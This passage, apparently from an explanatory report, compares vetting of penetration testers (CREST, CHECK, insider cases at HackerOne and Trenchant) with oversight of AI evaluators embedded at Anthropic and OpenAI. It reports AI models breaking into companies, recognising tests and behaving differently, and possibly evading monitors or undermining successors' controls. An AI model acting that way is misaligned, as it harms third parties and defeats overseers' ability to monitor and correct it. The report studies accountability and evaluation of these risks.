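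The Iowa case gives some reason to value procedural rules more than certificates. The testers' arrest had little to do with their skill or background, and a stricter exam wouldn't have prevented it. A rule like CHECK's, which brings everyone responsible for a relevant risk to the first meeting, might have prevented it if the client had recognised that the county was responsible for such a risk.

### The cost to small firms

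Critics can object that these schemes favour large, established companies. Much of the cost of joining is the same whatever a firm's size. If accreditation cost £30,000 a year in fees and staff time, a firm doing 10 tests a year would pay £3,000 per test and a firm doing 300 would pay £100. Newcomers also need references to win the work that would give them references. Two excellent testers can't normally attack a bank under the EU standards, which require three people. A freelancer can't lead tests for several CHECK firms, because each leader must be a permanent employee of one of them.

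Having fewer suppliers may raise prices and make many clients depend on the same few firms, as several AI developers did on Irregular.

The strictest rules apply only where a mistake could hurt many people. CHECK is for the public sector and critical infrastructure, and threat-led tests are for financial institutions whose failure could spread. According to the FMA, Austria has no national accreditation for testers who carry out DORA's more ordinary tests. Even for threat-led tests, DORA accepts a formal code of conduct in place of certification, and the standards allow exceptions when qualified testers are scarce. CREST assesses each type of service separately, so a small firm can apply for just the services it offers.

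This reply is convincing for requirements on insurance, background checks and data handling, because a small firm can leak a bank's secrets as easily as a large one. It is less convincing for required years of experience, especially in a new field where few people have any. Newcomers need a way to build a record under supervision. CHECK provides one by letting firms use subcontractors as team members, though not as leaders. A qualified outside tester can therefore work under an established leader before trying to start a CHECK firm.

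## When has vetting of penetration testers failed?

Five well-documented cases since 2020 show how a security firm that clients trusted, or someone on its staff, can cause harm. Two involve penetration testing firms. The other three come from related trades that depend on the same kind of trust: handling reports of software flaws, building hacking tools for governments, and helping companies that criminals are extorting. Because all five cases came to light, they can't show how often vetting fails unnoticed.

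### Dishonest insiders

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies. Researchers send it reports of flaws in a client's software, its staff check them, and the client pays for the useful ones. A new employee started sorting these reports in April 2022. Over the next two and a half months, this person used other people's reports to seek bounties from seven clients under the pseudonym "rzlr". According to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain* (2022), a handful of the reports earned bounties.

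HackerOne had checked the employee's background, criminal record and references. The company admitted that these checks "did not screen out the threat actor" (TechTarget, *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats*). Narrower permissions would probably not have helped either. HackerOne's founder Alex Rice told critics that the employee needed this data for their daily work (The Stack, 2022).

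A client exposed the scheme on 22 June, when it told HackerOne that a stranger had sent an intimidating message about a flaw very similar to one already reported, and explained why it doubted this was a coincidence. HackerOne's logs showed that only one employee had opened every report that clients found suspicious. The company identified a likely culprit within 11 hours, cut off the employee's access within 24, and dismissed them on 30 June. Someone using a Twitter account in the name of rzlr accused HackerOne of making "baseless claims".

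Logs like these are strong evidence once someone knows what has leaked. Suppose 50 employees each read a random tenth of all reports, and seven reports leak. The chance that a given innocent employee has read all seven is 0.1⁷, or one in 10 million, so the chance that at least one of 50 innocent employees has is about one in 200,000.

But HackerOne knew which reports to look up only because the thief had written to the affected companies. Andrew Braunberg, an analyst at Omdia, told TechTarget that an employee who fed the reports to criminals might have been harder to catch. HackerOne later promised to hire more staff to look for insider threats and to improve its software for spotting unusual access, according to extracts in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* (2022). It also planned to isolate data better and screen recruits more strictly.

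Monitoring is much weaker when the thief supervises it, as happened at Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant builds exploits and sells them to the US and allied governments. An exploit is a program that breaks into a device through a software flaw, often one that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Peter Williams, who became general manager in October 2024, stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

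The published accounts don't list the checks Williams had passed, but they were probably strict. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, and the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* quotes an FBI official who called his employer a "cleared" contractor. In 2016 he joined one of the firms that later formed Trenchant, and he first contacted the broker in April 2022, so no check in 2016 could have found his plan. A later review of his finances might also have missed the thefts. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the period of the thefts, which could have explained much luxury spending.

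Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams copied it to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, then used a personal computer to remove identifying details, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). He also had "super user" access, so he could see the network's activity logs and probably judge what would go unnoticed.

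The FBI told Trenchant in October 2024 that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. Trenchant let Williams oversee its internal inquiry. A developer who worked under him lost his job. The developer denied taking anything and said he'd had no access to the kind of exploit that had leaked. Williams sold another exploit in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents. In July he described to them how an insider might steal the code, and in August, when they confronted him with evidence, he confessed to stealing it that way.

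Separation of duties, or dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete or conceal it alone, might have stopped him sooner. For example, Trenchant could have required a second person to approve copying to a portable drive, and L3Harris could have given the inquiry to someone outside Trenchant who had no access to the code. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that prosecutors accused neither company of wrongdoing. The US government sanctioned the broker, but published accounts don't describe any changes at Trenchant. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, expected a review of the contractor's security procedures and argued that governments would still need private suppliers.

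Some insiders need a client's secrets to do their jobs. Angelo Martino negotiated on behalf of companies hit by ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. From April 2023, the ransomware gang BlackCat paid him to reveal the negotiating positions of five of his employer's clients, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. If a client offered $500,000 but was prepared to pay $2 million, the gang would know to hold out for the larger sum.

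Martino also carried out ransomware attacks with two other security professionals. The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences* identifies them as Kevin Martin, a negotiator at DigitalMint, and Ryan Goldberg, who worked for the incident-response firm Sygnia. BlackCat supplied the software in return for 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million, leaving each of the three men roughly $320,000. They also caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. All three pleaded guilty. Martino got 70 months in prison and the others got four years each.

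The Justice Department doesn't explain in its statements what the employers had checked, what they changed afterwards or how investigators first suspected the men. Martin joined Martino's company after the conspiracy began, but a search for convictions wouldn't reveal a crime that nobody had discovered. An employer's logs also might not show attacks that its staff made on strangers from their own computers. The betrayal of clients would be easier to limit, because a client could avoid telling the negotiator the most it would pay and approve each offer itself, although this would slow the negotiation somewhat.

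### An honest firm that gets hacked

Testers can also lose secrets when their staff are honest and skilled. In December 2020 the American security company FireEye (2020) announced that state-sponsored hackers had broken into its systems and stolen the tools its red team used to imitate attackers. FireEye had done this kind of testing for more than 15 years.

The stolen tools ranged from simple scripts to complete attack programs. Many were already public, and none contained a zero-day exploit. FireEye's announcement doesn't explain how the company discovered the theft. To help other companies protect themselves, FireEye published hundreds of rules that security software could use to recognise the tools, and a list of known flaws to fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) that the tools could help someone take over a system, but it had not yet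 received any reports of this.

FireEye's chief executive said the hackers who stole its tools had mainly looked for information about certain government customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *FireEye cybersecurity firm’s ‘Red Team’ tools hacked in ‘state-sponsored attack’*. A tester holds secrets from many clients, so a spy may learn more by breaking into the tester than into any one client. The hackers who attacked METR in 2026 may have had a similar reason.

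A client can guard against this by assessing the tester's own security before the test and limiting what the tester keeps afterwards. Neither measure will reliably stop a capable state, but deleting reports after the test leaves less for hackers to steal.

### A credential that may not measure skill

CREST runs exams for individual testers as well as accrediting firms. In August 2020 someone posted internal files from NCC Group, a large British testing firm and CREST member, on two public websites. Some concerned CREST's exams in network and web application testing. CREST first said the material was old and no longer in use, according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*. CREST updated the exams anyway and appointed an investigator from outside the security industry.

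The investigator interviewed 22 people and found 25 worrying files among about 400, according to Muncaster (2021), in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*. The worrying files included notes that candidates had written from memory after taking the exams. CREST concluded that some NCC employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements twice between 2012 and 2014. As their employer, NCC was "vicariously responsible", but CREST found no evidence that the firm knew of or approved the breaches.

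Leaked notes can turn a test of skill into a test of memory. Suppose the pass mark is 60% and a candidate can solve 45% of tasks they haven't seen before. If notes give away the answers to 40% of the tasks, the candidate can expect to score:

40% + (45% × 60%) = 67%

A candidate with an unfair advantage will probably pass, and clients will be unable to tell that certificate from one that a better tester earned. The investigation found no sign that this had happened, and NCC Group (2021) stressed that there was no evidence that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. The affair therefore shows only how a credential could stop measuring skill.

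CREST's rules already forbade sharing exam content, but accrediting a firm doesn't reveal what its staff tell colleagues who are about to sit an exam. CREST found out about the sharing at least six years late, and only because of the posting. Nobody has established who was responsible for the posting, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021).

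CREST let NCC remain a member but imposed new requirements on its security and procedures. CREST also began requiring members to make declarations about their training material. These declarations may discourage cheating, but the more direct remedy is to write new tasks regularly and re-examine certificate holders.

Such a remedy depends on an examiner who is willing to find fault. CREST's chair at the time was a director at NCC, and stepped aside from the investigation. A panel of executives elected by CREST's member firms then considered the investigator's findings. The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) describes how CREST angered some people in the industry by refusing to publish the investigator's full report because it contained confidential information. CREST published a statement and a report of its conclusions, but outsiders could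 not check them against the investigator's full findings.

### What carries over to AI testing

All three kinds of failure could happen at an organisation that tests AI models, and each needs a different safeguard.

| Failure | Safeguard in security work | A version for AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonest insider | Separation of duties, and monitoring that the insider doesn't control | The developer keeps its own record of logins, and nobody at the tester investigates a leak of material they could reach |
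| An honest firm that gets hacked | Good security at the firm, and prompt deletion of clients' secrets | The tester isolates keys and transcripts, and the developer checks this before granting access |
| A credential that no longer measures skill | Re-examination with new tasks | Testers regularly look for faults that an examiner has planted in an unfamiliar model |

Other habits from penetration testing seem to transfer to testing AI. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, told a workshop in October 2024 that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding them in other software. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises the discussion. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities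 she had seen in AI systems. A penetration tester's experience should be useful for those flaws at least.

AI testers need written authorisation as much as the testers in Iowa did, and theirs may have to cover more. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop that laws protecting security research need to cover other risks explicitly, such as bias and harmful output. A contract that mentions only "security testing" might therefore leave a tester unsure whether they may try to get dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. To avoid similar doubt, the contract should also name the models, accounts and connected systems that the tester may attack.

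Background checks can be used for testers of AI models, with the same limits. The rules for handling evidence need little change, because a transcript of a successful jailbreak is as sensitive as a report of an unfixed software flaw. If a testing organization records who opens each transcript and several of the jailbreaks later appear online, it can look for the person who read them all, as HackerOne did with vulnerability reports.

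### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank that loses confidence in its penetration tester can choose from hundreds of other accredited firms. An AI developer has far fewer choices, and four of the largest developers were using Irregular when its test environments failed. Dropping a vendor may mean delaying a release or hiring someone less skilled, so vendors face a weaker threat of losing business. A good replacement is also harder to identify. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the workshop that no clear frameworks showed which outside evaluators are trustworthy, and in what areas.

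Theft of a model's weights is also harder to remedy than theft of hacking tools. FireEye could help the whole industry defend itself against its stolen tools because they relied on flaws that companies could fix. Even a zero-day exploit loses its value once the software's maker fixes the flaw. Williams's buyer knew this and agreed in one contract to pay $10,000 a month for at least three months of follow-on support. A thief who copies a model's weights can keep running the model indefinitely, without the developer's later safety improvements. Developers can cancel a stolen key or train the model to resist a leaked jailbreak, but for the weights they have to rely almost entirely on preventing the theft.

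Rules of engagement depend on the tester being a person who understands the limits and has something to lose by ignoring them. In an AI test, much of the activity may come from the model itself. More careful vetting of Irregular's staff would not have revealed to developers that models would attack real companies. The closest equivalent to a background check on an agent is a trial in a sealed environment, but good behaviour there, like a clean criminal record, is only evidence about the past. Courts could punish Williams and Martino, which may deter other people but can't deter a model, so the limits on an agent have to be technical as well as written.

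A single flaw may also affect many companies. A flaw in a model's API, for example, affects the developer and every company whose product uses that API, and it isn't clear which of them a researcher should tell. Nicholas Carlini, who showed in 2024 how to extract part of a commercial model through its API, began his career as a penetration tester. He told the workshop that penetration testing is a standardised procedure with rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. He knew of no equivalent for AI flaws and wished for better established norms. He described his own practice as writing a research paper and posting it online.

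The problem can extend beyond one developer's customers, because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. If a vendor finds such a jailbreak while testing for one developer and tells only that developer, the others remain exposed. Telling the others may break the vendor's contract, and each additional recipient could leak the jailbreak.

Ordinary software has shared flaws too, and the security industry handles them through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the affected companies privately and gives them time to prepare a fix before publishing the flaw. At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a version for AI that includes a process for settling disputes about whether something counts as a flaw.

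The hardest part of disclosure rules to adapt to AI may be deciding when a flaw is fixed. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, pointed out that AI systems are probabilistic and that the mechanism behind a harmful output is difficult to identify. A developer might reduce a jailbreak's success rate from 20% to 1%, but a persistent attacker would still have a good chance of succeeding. A disclosure rule for AI therefore needs to state what success rate is low enough, or set a date after which the finder may publish. Developers and testers can agree on this in the contract, along with which other companies the tester may warn.

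## Can the public rely on a tester the developer has chosen?

A contract can settle whom a tester warns about a flaw, but the developer still chooses the tester, negotiates the contract and decides how much the tester may see. If those terms favor the developer, even an honest and skilled tester can make a model look better than it is. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that there are many questions about the field's independence, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outsiders. Since September 2026, both companies have responded by letting some testers work inside their offices, which lets the testers see more but also makes them more dependent on the companies.

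### How an honest tester can end up biased

Choosing testers can bias the results even if no tester changes its behaviour. Suppose ten teams with different methods test a model that has 20 serious flaws. The weakest team finds two, the next finds four, and so on up to the best, which finds all 20, for an average of 11. If the developer invites back only the five teams that found the fewest, the average falls to six on an equally flawed model. Flaws that testers miss may cause trouble after release, so a developer has good reason not to choose this way. But it may still gradually come to favour such teams because they finish on time and cause fewer arguments.

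Payment matters most when a result depends on judgement. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended on how METR counted cheating. A paid tester that wanted another contract could choose the defensible rule its customer preferred without falsifying anything, and might sincerely believe that rule was better.

A tester that refuses fees still faces some of this pressure. METR takes no fees from developers but relies on free use of their models, and a nonprofit that lost free use might be unable to afford the same tests.

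Testers also want to be invited back, and a developer can withhold its next model from them, as Anthropic did with AISI. A tester that knows this may soften a sentence or leave out a speculative worry, and each choice will seem reasonable by itself.

Confidentiality terms affect what readers see, whatever the tester believes. If a tester has public evidence that a model usually behaves well and internal evidence that it sometimes doesn't, a developer that consistently redacts internal material will remove more of the bad news than the good, even if it acts in good faith.

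Testers do have a reputation to protect, because a tester that nobody believes is of little use to a developer that wants to reassure the public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, which presumably limit moves between tester and company. These rules deal with ties that a tester can declare or give up, but the hope of future access is harder to regulate, because a tester can't give it up and keep testing.

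### The case for working inside the company

Apollo Research argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model come too late to catch some of the worst risks. While the developer is still using the model internally, a misaligned model might start running itself inside the company without permission, or try to corrupt the training of its successor. Other risks depend as much on the company as on the model, including on whether its monitors cover every use and how its staff respond to a warning. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI has shown that this affects how they behave.

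Apollo's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July, which it says arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. This is a good argument that final testing could not have caught the problem, but it doesn't show that an embedded evaluator would have, since OpenAI's own staff were already inside. Apollo also has an interest in the conclusion, because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

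Outsiders could still add expertise that employees don't, although Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than any third party could. Looking for scheming takes different skills from building models, and a specialist organisation can develop those skills and use them at several companies. Apollo says this works only if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry, rather than a special arrangement with one cooperative developer.

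In September 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, made a broader case in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, arguing that employee-like access to systems, staff and documents allows deeper and more flexible assessments under stronger security controls. More access usually means more risk, but an embedded evaluator can work on the developer's devices and network, so keys and transcripts need never reach the tester's own computers. METR's stolen key was on a researcher's private server, and a key that worked only on a laptop in the developer's office could not have been exposed that way.

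The security gain is greater for anything stored on a computer than for what people remember. Six evaluators who spend months inside a company will learn its methods and plans, and they may later work at a competitor's office. Having a variety of clients makes a tester less dependent on any one developer, but it also gives each developer more reason to worry about leaks.

GovAI's paper examines seven design questions about embedded assessments: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. A bad answer to one can undo good answers to the rest. For example, an evaluator who can read everything for a year is of little use to the public if the contract forbids publication. Freedom to publish is also of limited use if the evaluator arrives after the company has finished training and using the model, and can only describe what went wrong.

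GovAI recommends that developers start assessments now, covering at least how they monitor AI agents used internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to raise disputes.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic was the first to promise embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September. In October Anthropic announced that it had given METR such access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (which specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally).

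The table draws on the companies' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the OpenAI terms that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator and host | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Employee-like | Anthropic can't veto reports, but can require narrow redactions |
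| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved employees | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | For the first, checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR publishes independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
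| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, on site for six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | The internals of models, studied with Goodfire's own software | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

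Transluce has published its payment terms too. It and its staff accept no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides the devices and workspace. OpenAI also vets the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for a check, but a company could use them to keep out a persistent critic. It would help if testers published how many of their candidates a developer had turned down.

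The power to delay a report can be used well or badly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September gave companies time to fix problems before testers' findings were published. A delay makes sense for a jailbreak, which criminals could copy as soon as they read about it, but less sense for a finding that a company's internal tests are poor. If that finding is held back until after the next model is released, customers will start using the model without knowing how weak its tests were.

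Anthropic compares METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that the bank didn't choose and can't dismiss, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

METR's record at Anthropic so far gives some reason for confidence. Its report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research raised concerns about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A tester anxious to please Anthropic would probably have written a less alarming report. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can judge METR's willingness to publish bad news better than its reasoning.

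Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR's independent review of the break-ins by Claude models, so the review was useful before METR had reported any conclusion. A request from outside can make a company re-examine its own records, even if the outsider never sees anything the company couldn't have found alone.

### Did OpenAI deliver what it promised?

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme because the company started it voluntarily and the four organisations are credible, but he says it does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its separate promises under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from that stronger commitment, and hopes he is wrong.

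The testers support the narrower point about access. Transluce states that the access it will get is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can at least see the gaps.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training. This work could make models safer, and it is reasonable for OpenAI to want it, but it serves the developer more than it checks the developer on the public's behalf. Calling both kinds of work "assessment" may confuse readers. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire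 had declined. Declining suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an independent report to be about a possible buyer.

METR's role at OpenAI seems closer to what Altman described. METR is limited to one training run and the agreed access, but it can set its own priorities and choose its next searches and experiments. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, of how it monitors models. METR had already tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and reported several ways an agent could avoid it.

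Apollo made the most serious complaint in early December. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had planned to look at training, testing and internal use, and had already said the original terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

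OpenAI disputes this. Its head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while the two sides were still talking. Both accounts could be partly true if, as the word "initial" allows, OpenAI meant to begin with a small part of the access and add more. Even then, Apollo would have four months to work in and would not know when the rest would come.

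Nightingale, an AI safety group, sided with Apollo and wrote that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Its founder, Sydney Von Arx, had criticised the programme to NPR in November, so these two criticisms are not independent. But OpenAI's terms did let Apollo explain its working conditions in public, a right Apollo had negotiated and used. Under a stricter contract, the public might have received a confident report on one part of one training run and never learned what Apollo had hoped to examine.

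### Talking to employees

Confidentiality conflicts with scrutiny most directly when an employee knows something the documents don't show. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees who may talk to the evaluators. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

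OpenAI has a fair reason to want employees' claims confirmed, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of a project. A newspaper would check such claims too. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

The advance approval is harder to defend. Suppose an engineer believes that managers ignored a warning from a monitor. The engineer can't tell Apollo privately, because Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing the matter. The rule will mainly discourage employees with something awkward to report, who are the ones evaluators most need to hear from. A company could protect its secrets with less damage by letting evaluators speak to anyone in confidence and requiring confirmation only before publication.

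### The Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on 18 September, before either company had announced its terms. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

- evaluators that are independent of the company and keep full editorial control
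- several evaluation organisations with different expertise, free to disagree in public
- openness about methods, findings, access and terms, with only limited redactions
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees

Some signatories, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, have a stake in whether the public can rely on testers chosen by developers, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. The conditions are still useful regardless of who proposed them, because readers can check most of them against a published contract.

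Under the letter's independence criteria, a developer may pay an evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The developer may not own or govern the evaluator, or do other significant business with it. METR and Transluce appear to meet these conditions. Goodfire's status is less clear, because its work on OpenAI's training could count as part of the assessment or as a separate service.

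OpenAI does better than Anthropic on variety. It chose four organisations with different specialities, while Anthropic gave employee-like access to one and less access to its other evaluators. Anthropic does better on depth. Its terms for METR come close to meeting the Forum's last condition, while the access OpenAI gave Transluce and Apollo clearly does not.

The Forum would permit redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI can ask for the removal of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so "other non-public information" could cover almost the whole report. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

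The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though Transluce will study at least one. This conflicts with the purpose of embedding, because Apollo argued for embedded evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. For those risks, Transluce's public report will have to rely on what it learns from models that OpenAI has already released.

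The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there directly. This meets the Forum's demand for access to the board. It should help if OpenAI's managers are the problem and the committee is willing to overrule them, but the public won't be able to tell whether it helped.

Current arrangements address retaliation less convincingly than any other condition. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, but have not finalised the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates the terms of its second, which puts pressure on it even if OpenAI makes no threats. A contract for several assessments, signed before the first began and difficult for the developer to cancel, would remove much of that pressure. So would money from a source the developer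 doesn't control, which is one way to provide the secure funding the Forum wants.

### Why access is not evidence

Better terms would still not guarantee a useful report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and asks how to ensure that the results of this new access are useful. If readers learn only that six evaluators spent four months inside a company, they know how thoroughly the evaluators could look, but not what they tested or how strongly the results support any conclusion.

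One of the claims Apollo intends to assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted "subversion" during internal use, meaning attempts to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Suppose the company's models have worked on 10 million internal tasks, and evaluators read a random 10,000 of the transcripts and find no attempt. If the true rate of attempts is p, the chance of finding none is:

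(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The evaluators can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.03%, which still allows up to 3,000 attempts among the 10 million tasks. The calculation assumes that the readers would recognise every attempt and that the sample was random. If the company had picked the transcripts, 10,000 clean ones would be weak evidence of a low rate.

But a single clear attempt would disprove the claim. Narrow access therefore weakens reassuring conclusions more than alarming ones. If Apollo sees only one part of one model's training, it may still find a serious problem there, but it can't vouch for the rest.

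Developers and evaluators have proposed similar ways to show how evidence supports a conclusion about safety. In OpenAI's September principles, as Constantin describes them, a safety claim is a specific assertion that evidence can test, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately, and states what uncertainty remains. OpenAI asks assessors to check the evidence and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes building assessments around confirming or refuting developers' claims. It warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

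When an evaluation starts from the developer's claims, the developer can leave out the awkward ones. A company might make four well-supported claims about deception and none about whether its staff can switch off a monitor. Evaluators therefore need to be free to say which claims are missing. METR's freedom to choose its own experiments within OpenAI's training run is valuable for this reason.

OpenAI has separately written that the most useful evaluation reports state the claim a test was designed to examine and give evidence that the result is valid. Readers can judge reports from OpenAI's own programme by that standard. A report that met it would be more convincing than one that only listed the systems its authors could access.

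### Do developers act on what testers find?

Even a sound finding helps only if somebody responds to it. In a November 2026 Belfer Center paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of such responses. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

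They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks. They found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented for 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk.

The study counted a response only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because it includes any flaws they fixed quietly. If companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154 cases, they would have responded to 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, and the study's results would be the same. The reports also came from many kinds of tester, including some that no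 developer had chosen, so the figure doesn't show how companies treat the testers they invite.

Private engagements could do better than this average. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and a developer that has set aside desks and staff for an evaluator has some reason to listen. They could also do worse, because a study of published reports would not include findings that developers keep confidential. The Belfer study cautiously concludes that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses, and its method supports that conclusion.

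The study documented some use in government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. It compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

A developer could adopt part of this on its own. Its contract with an embedded evaluator could require it to publish a repair plan like the one banks must produce after a threat-led test. For each finding, the developer would state whether it accepted the finding, what it had changed, and when the evaluator could test the change. If a fix had to stay secret, the evaluator could confirm that it had seen the fix work.

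## Who checks AI testers today, and what does the law require?

A developer looking for an evaluator to sign such a contract has no official list to choose from. CREST and NCSC accredit penetration testing firms, but no body appears to do the same for organisations that test frontier AI models. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* was still recommending that somebody set up an accreditation programme. Britain has some certificates in AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are trustworthy, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found it difficult to judge their quality. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

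UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate may show that a tester has orderly procedures, but not that its staff can find a jailbreak.

### What developers rely on instead
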